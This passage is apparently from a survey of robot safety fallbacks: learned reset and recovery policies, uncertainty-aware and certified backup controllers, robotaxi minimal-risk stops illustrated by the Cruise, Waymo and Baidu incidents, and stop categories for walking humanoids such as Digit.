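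*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses the model only to propose actions, which model-based shields then check, because the model has no representation of the effects of its actions and no way to abstain. *ShieldVLA* (2026) is a training method, despite its name. A learned critic, a network that estimates danger, flags states from which safety is unreachable, and the training algorithm corrects the model's behaviour only in those states.

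*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether the camera images agree with the robot's own movements. If the arm has moved but the picture has not, the image may be old. The program constructs a corrected image and lets the robot act on it only after checking the movements that would result. This raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the images arrived late. If the images are too old to correct reliably, the program starts a "safe-failure procedure".

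Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, deal with a failure that a safety rule alone would not catch. A robot can make a harmless move that leaves it stuck, with no safe way to finish its task. Their program, VICS-G, reconsiders the model's choice when an alarm suggests trouble. It compares a few of the actions that the model rates as likely. In its simplest form, the ideal score for an action a is

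log π(a) + log P(a)

π(a) is the probability that the model gives to the action, and P(a) is the probability that the robot would then complete the task safely if it kept following the same model. The program chooses an action with π = 0.3 and P = 0.5 over one with π = 0.6 and P = 0.1, because 0.15 is greater than 0.06. An action that leads to a dead end has P = 0, so it is never chosen. The program cannot calculate P exactly while the robot is working, so it uses an estimate.

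In six simulated settings, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost, a running total of unsafe events, by 1.9% to 57.5%. The success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unaided model's. In one episode, which the researchers selected as an illustration, a robot had to find an apple. The unaided model failed the task with a safety cost of 23. A program that checked only the safety of the next move ended the episode early, with a safety cost of 3, before the robot found the apple. With VICS-G, the robot reached the apple with a safety cost of 11.

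VICS-G can choose only among actions the model proposed. If none passes its checks, the robot carries out the model's original choice. This reverses the order in a Simplex design, because the fallback is the learned controller that the program was supposed to correct.

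## Reset and recovery policies that the agent learns

VICS-G goes back to the model it was meant to correct because it has no other controller. Engineers who cannot write a backup controller by hand can train one. A reset policy learns to return the agent to its starting states, and a recovery policy learns to move it away from states where a constraint violation is likely.

### Leave No Trace: learning to undo the task

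A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do this. A forward policy learns the task and a reset policy learns to return to the start. The two take turns controlling the same robot but receive different rewards. When the task is to push a puck to a goal, the forward policy's reward depends on the puck's distance from the goal, and the reset policy's on the puck's distance from the start.

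The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may do. The learning algorithm estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reward that the reset policy would collect if the agent took action a in state s and the reset policy then took over. Later rewards count for slightly less. The program lets the forward policy's action through only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If an action's Q_reset is at or below the threshold Q_min, the agent discards the action and hands control to the reset policy, which the researchers call an early abort. If a reset earns 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the reset succeeds. A Q_min of 0.4 therefore blocks every action that leaves the agent with a 40% chance or less of getting back.

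This estimate may be wrong in states the agent has never visited. The researchers therefore trained an ensemble, usually of 20 networks with different random starting values, and compared three ways of combining their estimates. The optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below Q_min, the realist rule uses the average, and the pessimistic rule aborts if any one estimate is below Q_min. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program signals that a manual reset is needed.

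The main experiments used five simulated tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, are fully reversible. In the third, a robot arm can knock a puck out of reach. In the last two, running robots called the cheetah and the walker can fall off a cliff. On the puck task, the agent eventually earned the same reward as an agent that had a manual reset after every attempt, with half as many manual resets. On the cheetah task, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time stranded below the cliff.

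More cautious settings required fewer manual resets. In a gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On the puck task, letting the reset policy try four times instead of once cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter.

Resetting helped even when nothing could go wrong. An agent without a reset policy kept the ball in the cup after catching it, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below. In the peg task, the researchers gave the reset policy the harder job of inserting the peg. The forward policy pulled the peg out until an early abort stopped it, and as the reset policy improved, these aborts came further from the hole. The reset policy therefore practised on gradually harder cases and learned to insert the peg, which an agent trained only on insertion never did.

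### Why a reset policy makes an interfering default

In the ball task, the reset reward is the negative distance between the current state and the starting state. The impact penalty described earlier has the same form when the baseline is the starting state s₀ and there is no task reward:

0 − β · d(s ; s₀)

A reset policy is therefore an agent whose only goal is to minimise its impact as measured from the starting state.

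This suits training, where the ball has to leave the cup before the agent can practise catching it again, but it is a poor default for a robot at work. Suppose a household robot has laid the table, and meanwhile somebody in the house has opened a window. If a fault triggers a reset policy that returns the whole room to its starting state, the robot clears the table and shuts the window. Clearing the table undoes its own work, and shutting the window is interference, like taking the sushi off the conveyor belt.

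A reset policy has an incentive to change only what its distance measures. The cheetah's reset reward covers its own position and posture, plus a small penalty for effort, so changing anything else earns no reward. But a narrow distance also weakens the early aborts, which block an action only if it would make the measured quantities hard to restore. A robot whose reset reward covers only its posture could break a vase without triggering an abort, because it can still return to that posture.

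The abort rule also forbids some actions that an impact penalty would allow. In one gridworld, the agent could finish its task at either of two equally good goals, one of which it could never leave. The reset policy reliably kept it away from that goal. This was harmless because the other goal was available, and Eysenbach and colleagues assume that at least one of the best outcomes can be undone. Making an omelette violates that assumption because the eggs can't be unbroken. Under an impact penalty, a large enough task reward could outweigh the broken eggs, but the abort rule enforces the Q_min threshold however large the task reward is.

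### Recovery RL: learning to leave danger

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) objected in *Recovery RL* that requiring a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. Their recovery policy instead steers the agent toward a nearby safe state. It takes over when a critic, a network trained on recorded violations, estimates that the risk of another violation is too high.

Let cₜ be 1 if the state at time t violates a constraint and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm moves the critic's estimate Q_risk towards the target

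cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

A violation ends the episode, so a violating state has the value 1. The value of any other state is γ times the estimate for the next state and action, where γ is below 1 so that later violations count less. The task policy and recovery policy together determine the next action. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a violation if both policies remain in use, whereas Model Predictive Shielding tests only whether the backup would succeed.

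The recovery policy acts in place of the task policy when Q_risk for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold ε. On one navigation task, the discount factor γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. With these settings, a violation that is certain to happen in k steps gives a value of 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.33 for five steps and 0.26 for six, so the recovery policy takes control five steps before the violation. If the only risk is on the next step, it takes control when the probability of a violation exceeds 37.5%. A larger γ gives earlier warning, but if it is too large, the critic rates almost every state as risky and no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

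The recovery policy serves only to lower Q_risk. The researchers tried two versions, a network trained directly against the critic and a planner that used a learned model of the environment. Both started from data in which simple programs had caused violations on purpose, for instance by steering towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, the data contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them with violations. As few as 1,000 steps were enough for good performance.

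The task policy trains as if its proposed actions had been carried out, even when the recovery policy replaced them. When the researchers credited the executed actions instead, the agent rarely completed the task. Shield designers face the same choice of which action to credit.

The Recovery RL paper scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The paper also reports a test on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by an overhead camera. Over three runs of each method, Recovery RL's ratio on the robot was about three times that of the next best method.

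The researchers also recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | Trained network | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| da Vinci robot | 0% | not tested |

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high figures encouraging because the critic had detected the danger and could have requested human help. But the recovery policy either failed or took over too late, so the figures are less encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on it. On the real robot, the critic never detected the danger.

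As a default, a recovery policy leaves much more of the world unchanged than a reset policy does. It hands control back as soon as the task policy proposes an acceptable action, and the blocks the robot has already moved stay where they are. It can still interfere, but only where the designers' constraints apply. In the block task, a block that tilts by 15 degrees counts as a violation no matter who tips it, so the policy would have an incentive to stop a person from knocking the blocks over. A recovery policy also has no set state in which to stop, and Recovery RL never tested where the robot would end up if the policy ran indefinitely.

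### Learned recovery on robot arms

Learned recovery has recently moved from simulated mazes to everyday manipulation. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) adapted Recovery RL for a Franka robot arm that had already learned its tasks from demonstrations and was improving by practice. One task was to push a fragile object around a wall, and another was to kick a ball across uneven turf without losing it over the edge. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording successes, failures and escapes from near-failures. Over 50 practice episodes per task, adding the recovery policy reduced failures that needed human help by 73.1%. Practice also raised the arm's performance by 11.3% on average.

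The critic in this system simulates the next few steps with a learned model and adds up the predicted violations. Replacing it with Recovery RL's critic increased the number of episodes with failures by 14% to 92% across simulated tasks, with the largest increase in a task with a rolling ball. But even the full system failed in hundreds or thousands of episodes per task during a million steps of simulated practice.

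*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures after they happen, such as a ring stuck on the tip of a peg, whereas the systems above use recovery to avoid them. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, builds a simulated copy of the workstation and practises corrections there. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task, names the correction needed ("push the stuck ring down") and starts a separate recovery policy trained to follow such instructions. If no learned correction applies or the attempt fails, a person demonstrates a correction, and the recording becomes training data.

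Further training on the robots' own successes and on human demonstrations raised the task policy's average success rate on four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, or 62 successes in 80 trials. Adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%, or 70 in 80. On one task, people had to step in during seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth.

Recova combines features of a reset and a recovery. After each correction, the vision-language model compares the scene with images from the start of the task, but it checks only whether the scene is ready for another attempt, so objects do not have to return to their exact starting positions. One learned correction does undo part of the task, by taking a mahjong tile that the robot has drawn and returning it to the wall of tiles.

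Learned recovery can also protect a robot while it learns to walk. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery policy returns a simulated robot to an upright stance whenever it leaves a region that the designers consider safe. During training, a simulated cheetah had 255 times fewer falls than with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. A four-legged "ant" had 43 times fewer and a Unitree Go1 robot dog had 21 times fewer. These figures apply when the recovery policy is already trained.

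PPO learns only from its current policy's actions, so it cannot use Recovery RL's relabelled actions without bias. SafeExplorer adjusts the policy only for the steps that the policy chose, but counts the reward that the recovery policy collected afterwards. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives the correct average update for the combined system. The recovery policy remains active after training.

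### Needed where experience is thinnest

A learned fallback is most reliable in states like those in its training data, but it has to take over when something unusual has happened. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that ordinary demonstrations rarely include the states a robot needs to recover from. A dedicated recovery policy is trained on failures, but mostly those that somebody thought to stage or that the robot has already had. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

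*RoboRecover* (2026) measured how much an unusual starting point affects ordinary task policies. Six policies each completed at least 85.17% of a set of simulated tasks from the standard starting positions, but the best completed only 64.40% when continuing from states in which an earlier attempt had gone off course. A policy trained for recovery should lose less performance, but it can still fail often. On the simulated ant, 8.7% of SafeExplorer's recoveries ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate for the cheetah.

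Li and colleagues had so few recordings of failures that they stopped training the recovery policy once practice began, and found that this made practice safer. The task policy kept changing, however, and could in principle lead the arm into states that the recordings did not cover.

One response is to detect unfamiliar states with an ensemble, since networks trained on the same data tend to disagree about states that are rare in that data. Leave No Trace provides modest evidence that this helps. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. Adding networks to larger ensembles reduced the resets only slightly.

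In the gridworld, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule for using the ensemble's estimates, and it failed to solve the task with the other two rules when Q_min was high. On the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. The researchers concluded that the ensemble helped mainly by giving less biased estimates in new states.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, go further and treat unfamiliar situations as failures. Their filter relies on a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each action. One such model was trained without examples of a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the researchers used it to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied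 on this prediction would have let the car enter.

Their filter therefore uses the safety margin

min { ℓ(z) ; κ · (ε − u) }

Here ℓ(z) is the margin to known failures in the predicted state z, u is the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, ε is the largest disagreement allowed, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the predictors disagree by more than ε. The fallback policy learns to maximize the lowest combined margin along its path, so it steers towards states that are safe and familiar. The researchers report that it prevented failures in simulation and on a real arm, including while a person used the arm to play Jenga.

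They choose ε from recordings of familiar situations, so that the filter classifies them as familiar with at least a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar danger, because the predictors can agree on a wrong prediction. The fallback policy is also trained inside the world model, so it is least reliable if the robot is already in an unfamiliar situation when the policy takes over.

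### Learned backups with a certificate

A stronger approach is to give the learned policy only the part of the task that a computer can check. Yun and colleagues use a two-part backup controller for a quadrotor, like Bastani's. A learned policy brings the drone to a small set of states around an equilibrium, and a linear controller then holds it there. They prove that this set is invariant. The learned policy's training objective is βᴺ if the drone arrives safely after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero if it never arrives. The policy therefore learns to arrive quickly, but gives priority to arriving safely.

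As in Model Predictive Shielding, the filter checks the learned policy by simulation, so no proofs about the policy are needed. If the policy performs badly in an unfamiliar state, the filter keeps the drone out of that state, so bad training makes the drone more restricted but not less safe.

The learned backup outperformed a hand-designed one when the drone had to follow a loop without crossing a 3-metre ceiling, which was half a metre below the top of the loop. The hand-designed backup could recover from 60% of the states relevant to this task, and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. With more states available, the drone's average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. The drone relied entirely on the filter for safety, and it crossed the ceiling in every episode when the researchers removed the filter after training.

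The learned policy in that system trains in simulation before the drone flies. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the machine safe while the backup itself is still learning. They start with hand-designed backup controllers, which guarantee a recoverable set, and add a neural network as another backup. The machine explores inside the combined recoverable set, which grows as the network improves and does not shrink if the network performs badly at first. They report no violations during training, but they demonstrated the method only on an inverted pendulum.

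Other researchers keep the backup simple and learn a different component. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the backup is a fixed linear controller, and a neural network learns the set of states in which that controller is safe. A verification program then proves that the controller keeps the machine inside this set. The proof uses a neural-network approximation of the machine's dynamics, so it depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

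Yun and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the engineers know the dynamics, which they often do for a drone but seldom for a gripper among loose objects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The learned controller runs only while the system calculates that the state is recoverable despite this uncertainty. Otherwise, a linear backup controller drives the machine to a verified invariant set, which the designers must supply.

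A verified set gives a learned backup a place to end up, which Recovery RL's policy lacks, but the machine can still be moving there. Yun and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane, and the verified set was centred on driving down the middle of the lane at 5 m/s.

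## Robotaxis that stop or pull over

Yun and colleagues' simulated vehicle can keep driving on its backup controller indefinitely, but regulators expect a real driverless car to stop if it cannot continue its trip. Robotaxis have used their fallbacks many times in real traffic. One dragged a pedestrian along the road, and others blocked an ambulance and a fire engine.

### The minimal risk condition

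*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The car reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must perform one after an accident, when a failure prevents it from driving, and when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, such as heavy rain or the edge of its service area. Passengers can also request one.

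The manoeuvre must end at a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe fault. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, and one moving at 108 km/h needs 112 metres. The car may drive off again only after its self-checks or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change these definitions.

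The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, has a similar definition, which describes a "stable, stopped condition" for use when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Neither definition specifies where the car has to be.

A robotaxi usually either stops in its lane or pulls over. Stopping in the lane takes a few seconds and requires little more than working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane, but it leaves the car in the way of traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must keep driving while it finds a free space and detects anyone in its path, possibly just after one of its systems has failed. Either manoeuvre is a better default than the null action, which crashes the car on the winding road, but both can do harm in the wrong place.

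The United Nations is preparing rules that leave open whether a car stops in its lane or pulls over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) circulated one of them, UN Regulation 185, as a draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The texts call the state the car ends up in a "mitigated risk condition". A guidance proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives four examples of where a car might stop but prescribes none of them: in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

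In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, the standards body SAE International pointed out that manufacturers have to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, because the draft does not define "unsafe location".

### Cruise: a stop followed by a pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi steered right and braked hard, but still hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

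Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software's collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put, based on who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk and disruption, and it makes sense when two cars have scraped each other in moving traffic and another driver might run into them. The software classified this collision as lateral, so the car pulled over. But the pedestrian was on the ground in front of the car, and the car pulled her forward.

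Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found three errors behind the decision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

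The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise updated the subsystem that chose between the fallback manoeuvres, not the manoeuvres themselves, and reported that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise also estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would have one every 100 to 1,000 days.

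Requiring the car to check itself before moving might not have helped. The European regulation allows a car to return to normal driving after an accident if self-checks clear it, and a self-check that used the same wrong information about the collision could have passed. The regulation also requires a car that has been in an accident to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise car did roughly that when it stopped and then tried to reach a safer place.

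California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after. Cruise later said it was "profoundly remorseful". By then its chief executive had resigned and it had laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise eventually ceased operations.

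### Waymo: waiting for a person to confirm

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and many traffic lights went dark, which caused a different problem for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars stop and take turns. In some cases, though, the software sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

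This remote confirmation is a fallback for when the software is unsure about a junction, and it is meant to keep the car from entering when it should not. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced it out of caution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but requests for confirmation came faster than the assistants could answer them.

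In a timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

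A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes in traffic.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an assistant. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of an intersection, while other drivers swerved around them.

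*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. A Waymo also blocked a fire engine near an active fire, even though the city had twice messaged the companies to avoid the area. First responders recorded moving at least four driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. The agency admits that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it thinks its staff were too busy to report everything.

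Waymo's help line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. Suspending the service did not free the cars already stuck. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have less reason to ask for confirmation. It also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. The blocked ambulance suggests that the share of signals handled correctly is the wrong measure of harm, even if Waymo's claim about the signals is true.

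The update covers power cuts that Waymo can detect and cars it can contact. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, raises the case of a blackout that also takes down wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to ask a person for help. Smith also doubts that pausing in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. Engineers classify a car as "level 4" if it can reach such a condition without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in traffic where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over. For four years, Smith has pushed for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify as a minimal risk condition.

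### Baidu: stopped in the middle lane

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, which runs hundreds of cars in the city. Police attributed the halt to a "system malfunction" but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Nobody reported any injuries, and Baidu did not immediately comment.

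The fallback here seems to have been to stop on the spot and wait for staff. One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and its screen showed a message saying help would arrive in five minutes, but no one came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out.

Stopping on the spot protects people from a car that can no longer be trusted to drive, and on a quiet street it creates few new problems. But some of the Wuhan cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides. A driver who comes upon a stationary car at 80 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 74 metres to stop. Some passengers were afraid to get out and stayed in the stationary cars, where they were at risk of being hit from behind.

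Pulling over would have been safer for them if the cars could still do it. Without knowing what failed, it is hard to say whether the designers chose the wrong manoeuvre or the malfunction left the cars unable to do anything else.

### When a whole fleet does the same thing

Other drivers can get around one robotaxi stopped at a junction, but hundreds of stopped robotaxis can block a district. Cars from the same fleet are likely to stop together because they run the same software and depend on the same remote staff.

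Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a remote assistant 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, ten cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it less than 0.2% of the time. A company that can help 20 cars at once would therefore almost always have enough capacity. But if a blackout makes a third of the cars need help at the same moment, more than 300 will have to wait. Neither ordinary driving nor testing one car at a time would reveal this shortage, and an impact penalty that covered only a single car's surroundings could also miss the blocked traffic.

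Smith noticed that some of the stopped Waymos in San Francisco were also blocking other Waymos, so the company might have to free certain cars first. Remote assistance that treats every car as independent can't determine that order.

A waiting robotaxi also drains its battery, because it has to power its computers and sensors, much as a hovering drone has to power its motors, though the car's charge lasts far longer. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that after the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, Waymo's electric cars sat in gridlock until some of them apparently ran out of charge in the road. Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to remove them. A car with an empty battery can't pull over even if a remote assistant tells it to.

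Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to the Cyprus Mail. Koopman thinks that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. San Francisco's transport agency asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city.

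California's new rules partly address the problem. Emergency officials can declare an "avoidance area", and the company must direct its cars to leave it or stay out. These emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, days before the fireworks. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company applying to run a driverless service to report how often its cars became immobilised during the previous year. But an immobilised car cannot leave an area when ordered to, and a similar message had already been sent when a fire engine met a Waymo in December.

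The European Union has limited fleets differently, by allowing manufacturers since 2022 to register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. The March 2026 amendment prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at low speed in car parks, where a sudden stop does less harm than on a ring road.

### Facts the car does not have

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the Baidu cars in the middle lane should probably have moved if they could. Since no single manoeuvre suits both cases, the software has to choose, and the right choice can depend on something its sensors missed.

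A rough calculation shows how certain the software would need to be. Let p be the probability that a person is under or in front of the car, D the harm done by driving into or dragging that person, and S the expected harm from leaving the car in its lane. If pulling over has no other risks, it does less harm on average than staying put only if

p · D < S

On a slow city street, D might be 10,000 times S, so the car should pull over only if p is below 0.01%. On a ring road, where somebody may crash into a stationary car, D might be only 100 times S, which raises the threshold to 1%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a fixed rule such as "always stay put after a collision" would be about right on the city street but too cautious on the ring road.

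The calculation is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. Cruise's software misjudged where the woman was, so it could have applied the right threshold and still pulled over. The same perception error can cause a collision and lead the car to choose the wrong manoeuvre afterwards. To be safe despite such an error, a backup manoeuvre must be safe in every situation that the car's sensors might have misread, and neither stopping nor pulling over meets that standard on every road.

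A remote assistant can supply some of the missing facts. Someone looking at the car's camera images might have realised that the pedestrian was still there, and someone who has heard the news knows why the traffic lights are dark. But the car has to do something until the assistant answers, and if it waits in its lane, then waiting there is its fallback. Waymo's blackout marking avoids part of this problem by notifying every car in the region of the outage before any of them has to request help.

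Regulators have begun to address the wait for remote help separately. California now requires companies to document how quickly their remote assistants respond and the average and maximum delay in the connection. In October 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a working paper to the UN group that develops the global rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper suggests possible new requirements for how an automated car must perform when expected remote support does not come.

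## A humanoid robot that sits down

Unlike a stopped car, a humanoid robot that has stopped walking still needs power to stay upright, so its engineers have to decide when to cut the power and what posture the robot should be in by then. Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit robots carry bins in factories and warehouses, designed its newest model to sit down.

### Three ways to stop a machine

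IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. The American standard NFPA 79 has the same three, according to Control Design.

- A category 0 stop removes the power immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
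- A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on afterwards.

All three work for an arm bolted to the floor. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. It could hit something nearby, but it cannot fall over. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stops.

| Stop category | Bolted-down arm | Walking biped |
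|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brakes to a halt, perhaps off its path | Falls |
| 1 | Stops on its path, then loses power | Balances to a standstill, then falls when the power goes, unless its posture is stable without power |
| 2 | Stops and holds its position under power | Stands for as long as its motors, sensors and software keep working |

Brakes in the biped's joints would not make category 0 safe, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride topples.

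A category 2 stop keeps the biped standing, but *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, states that this category may not be used to shut a machine down when there is danger. The restriction makes sense for an arm, because the danger may come from the motors or software that the stop leaves running, but on a biped those same motors and software prevent a fall.

A category 1 stop can resolve this conflict if its controlled part ends in a posture that needs no power, such as sitting on the floor. The seated postures are then an invariant set with the motors off, and the robot's recoverable set contains the states from which it can sit down safely. Cutting power to a seated humanoid changes almost nothing around it, so the robot now has something close to a null action, which it lacked while walking.

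Larger robots are more dangerous when they fall. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A rigid pole of that height, released at a lean of 5 degrees, would hit the floor about 1.3 seconds later with its tip moving at about 7 m/s. A robot has joints and would fall differently, but anyone standing within two metres of it would have about a second to get away. Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but few people have worked beside a large one so far.

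### Digit's earlier stops

The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility then added an onboard safety controller. It is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which Digit performs when someone presses the emergency button or communication fails. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

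Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet "performance level d". In ISO 13849, this level corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would reach a million hours in 100 days. The rating covers only the safety function's control system. Even if the controller triggers a stop correctly and on time, the robot can still fall because it was in a bad position to stop.

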